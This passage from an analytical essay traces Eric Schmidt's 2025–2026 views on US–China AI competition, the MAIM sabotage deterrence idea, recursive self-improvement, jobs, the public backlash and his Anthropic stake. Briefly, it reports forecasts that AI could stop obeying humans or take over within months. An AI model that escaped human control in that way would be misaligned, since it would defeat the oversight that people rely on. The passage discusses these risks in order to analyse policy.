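The danger of escalation is harder to answer. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence, but both governments could sincerely claim to be defending themselves.

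*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the people in charge already believe in it, and that some of them will always be unaware of it. The paper doesn't claim that racing is safer, and leaves open which course carries the greater risk of nuclear war. In July, Schmidt gave a good reason for caution when he recalled Kissinger's fear that the United States and China would stumble into a world war over something small, as Europe did in 1914. A cyberattack on a data center is the kind of small event Kissinger had in mind. Schmidt takes part in one of the unofficial dialogues that Kissinger started to keep the two countries talking.

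RAND researchers have since proposed gentler alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, so that the country has less to fear from a rival's attack or head start. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which each side would leave its projects exposed.

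### Ten data centers or a million servers

All of this assumes a small number of targets. In the July episode Schmidt imagined a world with ten top models, five in the United States, three in China and two elsewhere, though he said he was making the numbers up. Each would need a data center drawing several gigawatts, and governments would nationalize them all in some way. He compared the data centers to a place he had visited in his military work, where the United States keeps plutonium in a base inside another base, with even more machine guns. He thought this would "absolutely" be stable, because presidents would know where the data centers were and could call each other about them.

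Schmidt expected that most countries would have to choose a partner. In November he praised Saudi Arabia for hosting American data centers, doubted that Europe could build very large ones at its energy prices, and worried that much of Africa would benefit little from AI.

In the other future he described, similar ability would run on a small server. There would be far too many machines to guard, many of them running open-weight models, and their users might include terrorists or North Korea. "We have no control regime for that," he said. He suspected the world would end up with a mixture of ten models at the top, a hundred slightly smaller ones, then thousands, and eventually billions on phones.

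In distillation, a developer puts perhaps 10,000 questions to a strong model and trains a smaller one on the answers. American companies accused DeepSeek of doing this. According to the summary of episode 207, Schmidt said the copy performs about as well for roughly 1% of the original training cost. He also said that people who believe in ever bigger models object that specializing a model makes it more brittle.

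If that 1% is roughly right, it undermines rules based on the size of a training run. Schmidt said the Biden administration had wanted to regulate models, open or closed, that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. If computation falls in proportion to cost, a distilled copy of a model at that threshold would take about 10^24 operations, and nobody would have to report it. The Trump administration dropped the rule.

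Schmidt nevertheless favours open source because he thinks open competition lets people move faster. In January 2025 he wrote an op-ed urging the United States to invest in it as an answer to DeepSeek, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July he worried that countries outside the West would choose free models because they were cheap, and that leadership would pass to China. He asked how a company could raise $50 billion for a data center and then give the product away, but he had no answer.

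### Open weights and chip controls in practice

By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the best closed ones. That gap is still significant, because METR finds that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so a model six months behind would manage tasks about a third as long. But it gives governments very little time to prepare before open-weight models can do what the best closed models do today.

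In March 2026 Schmidt named DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as Chinese open-weight models and admired their makers for building them despite American limits on chips, according to The Singju Post.

He had expected such models to appeal mainly outside the West, but Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. He was also too sweeping in March when he said that China's approach was all open. Chinese companies also have to pay for their data centers, and Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max.

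Chip controls suit Schmidt's first future better than his second because they can slow a company that needs many advanced chips to train the next very large model. Even then, a ban on shipping chips to China doesn't by itself stop a Chinese company from renting them abroad. In July 2025, Schmidt asked what would happen if someone misused the new Arab data centers to train models.

Chip controls don't stop the spread of a model that anyone can download, and distilling a model takes far less computing than training the original. Schmidt's remark about the missing control regime still holds.

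### A modest Chernobyl

Schmidt has often compared a future AI disaster to Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear reactor that exploded in 1986. In July 2025 he said that any of his tripwires could start a "mini Chernobyl event" that would fix the danger in people's minds, and that governments should begin talks well before then. In March 2026 Diamandis raised the idea again in stronger words, asking whether the world might need a modest, Chernobyl-like event with deaths to wake up. Schmidt said yes as a prediction, and immediately added, "I'm not endorsing that."

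His example was a biological or nuclear attack "spawned" by AI, and he hoped it would be small. He imagined that the leaders of the United States and China would then meet, admit that they were in brutal competition and hated each other, and agree that they were all in this together. He thought it would happen but didn't know when.

The comparison with Chernobyl has two problems. First, the harm from an engineered disease may not stay modest, and according to the November summary, Schmidt considered biological threats the hardest to contain. Second, Chernobyl was an accident at the Soviet Union's own power station, whereas after an attack each government would want to know whose model the attackers had used. If the model was Chinese or American, the first meeting between the governments might not be friendly, and it could be worse under MAIM, which leads both sides to expect sabotage.

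Governments have reached limited agreements on AI without a disaster. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. They recognized that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but set no binding limits. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments took five months to adopt a treaty on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it.

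## 2026: AI that improves itself, and the public reaction

Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the surest way to provoke sabotage is to let AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Whether anyone has begun to do this depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement, a term Schmidt has used for several different things.

| Occasion | Is it happening? | What he meant by it |
|---|---|---|
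| Think-tank talk, April 2025 | Yes | AI writes some of the code that laboratories use in AI research |
| Moonshots, recorded June 2025 | Yes, "within limited functions" | Systems learn as they run |
| Harvard, December 2025 | No | A system learns without anyone telling it to |
| Moonshots, March 2026 | No | A system decides what to learn, makes discoveries and reports them |

In his April talk at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded, Schmidt said that AI was reportedly writing 10 to 20% of the code in OpenAI's and Anthropic's research programs, and that this was "called recursive self improvement", according to the transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quotes him as saying at an event at the same think tank that computers "don't have to listen to us anymore".

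By December he was using a much stricter definition. He told a Harvard forum that self-improvement was "not true today", because whoever sets up a big data center still has to tell it to learn, Brown and Rudavsky reported in the student newspaper (*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*). He added that somebody would eventually have to say "We just went too far", and that people hadn't agreed where that point was. In March 2026 he gave the clearest test so far, which was to tell a system to start, learn everything, discover things and say what it learned. "That query doesn't work yet," he told the summit audience, according to The Singju Post. He said laboratory tests had shown self-improvement only in limited cases that were "kind of demos".

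Most of Schmidt's apparent reversal disappears if the strict definition is used throughout. By his account, no system could set its own questions in June 2025, December or March. The April definition would have led him to the opposite answer. By March 2026, he was reporting that everyone he knew in Bay Area software had gone from doing 80% of the work themselves to doing 20%, so self-improvement in the April sense had increased greatly by the time he said it wasn't happening.

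He does seem to have changed his mind about how to get there. At Harvard he talked as if more data, chips and electricity would keep producing new abilities until AI could think for itself. In March Blundin asked whether scaling would be enough or AI needed another breakthrough. Schmidt, who had just spent a week reviewing research on self-improvement, answered that the scientists didn't agree on an approach and that it was too early to know.

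Reports differ on his timing. Brown and Rudavsky reported his Harvard estimate as four years, while Marketing AI Institute's *AI Teaching Itself?* reported it as two to four. Two years may have been San Francisco's figure and four his own. That would fit his July rule that San Francisco's dates are off by up to a factor of two, but neither report splits the estimate that way.

### A million researchers who need no housing

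In March Schmidt explained why people in San Francisco expect so much from self-improvement. In his example, a technology company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an agent that can do AI research. The company doesn't have to pay or house its agents, so it can run as many as its electricity allows, perhaps a million. It measures progress by its models' test scores, which were already rising and now rise far more steeply. Schmidt called this "essentially a superintelligence moment".

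The summary accompanying one transcript describes Schmidt as "predicting recursive self-improvement within 2-3 years", but he attributed that timeline to people in San Francisco and introduced the argument with the words "in this thinking".

Schmidt had made the same argument himself in July 2025, according to Moonshots, when he explained why he expected AI savants in every field within five years. He said that adding a million AI scientists to the human ones would speed up improvement. He accepts this mechanism but attributes the early date to people in San Francisco. He also thinks their belief is partly psychological, because the people building these systems are watching their own skills lose value. He had felt this himself and reacted with "it's over" when AI wrote a C compiler, a complicated program that translates code into machine instructions.

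There would probably be enough electricity for a million agents. Schmidt said in the same session that new chips use 2 kilowatts each. If every agent kept one chip busy, a million would draw 2 GW, as much as five data centers of the size he called standard. At his figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $100 billion. One chip can often serve several agents, so the cost could be lower.

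But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If a company multiplies its researchers by a thousand without adding chips for experiments, each researcher can run about a thousandth as many. The agents would have to be very good at choosing which experiments to run.

The speed of research also depends on how much of it people still have to do. Suppose agents take over 80% of research, the share Schmidt gave for programming, and do it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes five times faster, however many agents the company has. If agents take over 99%, it goes a hundred times faster. Most of the possible speedup therefore depends on whether AI can do the last few percent, the parts of research that people find hardest to hand over.

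### The evidence and the forecasts

METR's November 2026 report supports the argument that progress is getting faster. The length of tasks that models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, about half the seven months that METR first estimated in March 2025. Models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, where a company can't simply let its agents run until the score improves. But faster progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because the companies were also spending far more on chips.

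Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the boom in solar power and batteries early, took the sceptic's side in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). His question is fair, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and if writing code were enough, the explosion should be visible by now. One possible answer, based on the arithmetic above, is that automating most of the work gives a useful speed-up but nothing like an explosion while people remain the bottleneck.

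People were still the bottleneck in August. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), they were still choosing the research goals, even as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that "We are now, like, in the singularity." Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, was more careful, saying that the technology was still far from full self-improvement, though he thought it would probably get there within the next few years. Models already help design parts of other models, which he compared to using steam engines to build the next steam engines. Bao's Chinese-language report, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* (2026), adds that researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI at the same conference expected full self-improvement in 2027 or 2028. So people with direct knowledge do hold the belief that Schmidt attributes to San Francisco.

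METR's report then led many forecasters to bring their dates forward. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions, including that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Many others were sceptical, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered some of them in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because the reader did and saw nothing of the kind. Patel replied that he had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

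Informed optimists and sceptics are closer than they seem. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that either probability justified serious planning. Schmidt's four-year timeline looks cautious compared with these forecasts.

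### Booing in Arizona

The Moonshots interviews got little press coverage, and most of it repeated what Schmidt had said. Smith's article on episode 183 put Schmidt's phrase about AI's "natural limit" in the headline. Much of the rest consists of transcripts and summaries. The same views got a much rougher reception when he presented them to audiences other than paying attendees at an abundance summit.

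On Friday 15 May 2026, Schmidt spoke at the University of Arizona's graduation in Casino Del Sol Stadium. (Some reports say Sunday, but the university's own account, *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026), confirms Friday.) The booing started before he reached the lectern and grew louder when he mentioned AI, according to PC Gamer's *I understand that fear* (2026). It was loudest when he told graduates who didn't care about science that AI would "touch everything else as well".

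Not all of the booing was about AI. Some students had planned a protest over a 2025 lawsuit in which a former girlfriend accused Schmidt of sexual assault. He denies the claims, and the case went to arbitration in March 2026, according to Aftermath's *The Kids Are All Right*. But students at the University of Central Florida and Middle Tennessee State University booed other speakers for talking about AI the same month as Schmidt's speech, as SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026) noted.

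Schmidt told the graduates that he understood their fear that "the jobs are evaporating". He called it rational and said that social media algorithms were amplifying it. He said that talking as if the future were already decided meant surrendering their agency. AI would certainly shape the world, he said, and the question was whether they would help shape AI. He advised them to "find a way to say yes", and said that people offered a seat on a rocket ship shouldn't ask which seat.

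Aftermath objected that the only power Schmidt offered students was to help AI advance. That is harsh, but he did offer them a choice only about how to take part, not whether to. It didn't help that two months earlier he had said that no government or company could stop AI.

Schmidt had been more relaxed about young people in July 2025. He said then that teenagers were faster and smarter than his own generation, and "They're just going to be fine." Earlier in that episode, he had said it was "pretty clear that junior programmers go away". Junior programmer is the first job for new computer science graduates. In March 2026, he advised universities to drop everything and design a first-year course on how to instruct AI systems, to start that September. He admitted that universities were completely opposed.

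### Welders and glue people

In July 2025 Schmidt argued that AI would be good for employment over the next five or ten years. Overall, he expected "more people with higher paying jobs". He said automation starts with the most dangerous and lowest-status jobs and works upwards. In his example, a welder who learns to operate a robotic arm earns more, and the company increases its output and profit. An intelligent assistant would help with the retraining that people normally resist. He expected "plenty of dislocation", but thought growth would create new work, as Amazon had created jobs in warehouses and delivery vans. Falling birth rates also meant that countries needed more output from each worker.

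In an October 2026 conversation with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Schmidt recalled spending 12 hours a day in meetings at Google and said AI could remove much of this "coordination tax". *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) reports that a friend of Schmidt's had just laid off 20% of his workforce, including the "glue people" who plan, coordinate and pass information around. Schmidt guessed that a company of 10,000 had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", and advised its boss to find a legal and humane way to move them out.

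Schmidt's two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about total employment and the other is about large companies, and workers who leave one employer can find another. He had already imagined, in July, a finance chief who wants to replace a thousand engineers with 50. But the glue people lose their jobs, unlike the welder, who kept his and got a raise, so the October version depends on new companies hiring them. Schmidt didn't say which companies or for what work. In March he had predicted a few very large firms and a great many very small ones, "because you don't need as many people".

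The couple of thousand also looks like his friend's 20% applied to a larger company. One layoff is weak evidence of how many coordinators a business can lose before things start to go wrong, and the problems might take a year or two to show. Schmidt thinks companies will still need great salespeople because selling is "a human deal", but his description of those meetings at Google, "person, person, person, reason, narrative", makes them sound just as dependent on people.

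### Marketing and the pace of AI

In the November 2026 elections, American voters turned against data centers. Technology companies responded with cash and concessions, according to *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026). The hostility had been building for months. In May, officials in Hill County, Texas, where developers planned eight data centers, stopped data center construction in unincorporated areas for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had also started programs before the elections to keep their data centers from raising household electricity bills.

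Schmidt blamed the industry's messaging, telling Axios that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and that it talked about the negatives without the positives. TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits* replied that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Gemini themselves, and that they can appreciate the benefits and still be unhappy.

He has some support on communication. In April, Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that "Tech people have never been great communicators." But Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) criticised the message that people must get on the AI train or be left behind. Schmidt gave a similar message three weeks later, when he told a stadium full of graduates to get on the rocket ship.

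Better marketing wouldn't address one of the main complaints about AI, which is its pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found a majority against the current speed of development. Someone can be fully persuaded that AI will cure diseases and still want it to arrive more slowly. Schmidt's position does little to address that concern, since he had said in March that he wasn't suggesting slowing anything down.

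### What Schmidt owns

Schmidt told the March 2026 audience about two of his businesses. He also praised Anthropic, without mentioning that he owned part of it.

| Interest | What he said about it in March 2026 | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Data center company | That he had started it with friends | The American power shortage; private power for data centers |
| Relativity Space, a rocket maker he also runs | That it was why he favoured data centers in space | Data centers in orbit |
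| Anthropic, a stake of about 1% | Nothing | Claude as evidence of rapid progress; no AI bubble; AI replacing coordinators |

Of these, the Anthropic stake has by far the highest publicly known value. According to Fore, it could be worth $20 billion if the company goes public at its target valuation of $2 trillion. The size of the stake became public only in October 2026, although in May SiliconANGLE had listed Anthropic among the investments of Schmidt's family office. In March, Schmidt had said Anthropic had done "a fantastic job" of raising money and had become a leader in AI agents for businesses. His main evidence for the San Francisco consensus was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

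The conflict matters most for what he told Tangen about a bubble. He said there wasn't one and pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which he said was growing twice as fast as Google's ever had, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), an article in Ukrainian. Paying customers are evidence of demand, but not that the revenue will cover the cost of the data centers, and an investor with $20 billion riding on a stock market listing is a poor judge of whether it will. Sekhon, whose employer is spending about $200 billion this year, said in August that the revenue didn't cover the cost yet, as Bao reported.

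After Schmidt's ABC interview in 2024, Gizmodo accused him more broadly of promoting his own investments when he warned about AI, since he had an AI defence startup. Fear can help to sell defence technology. But in March he said that self-improvement "is not happening yet" and that the science for it didn't exist, which went against his interests. He owned part of a leading AI company, and his audience would have been delighted to hear that the explosion had begun.
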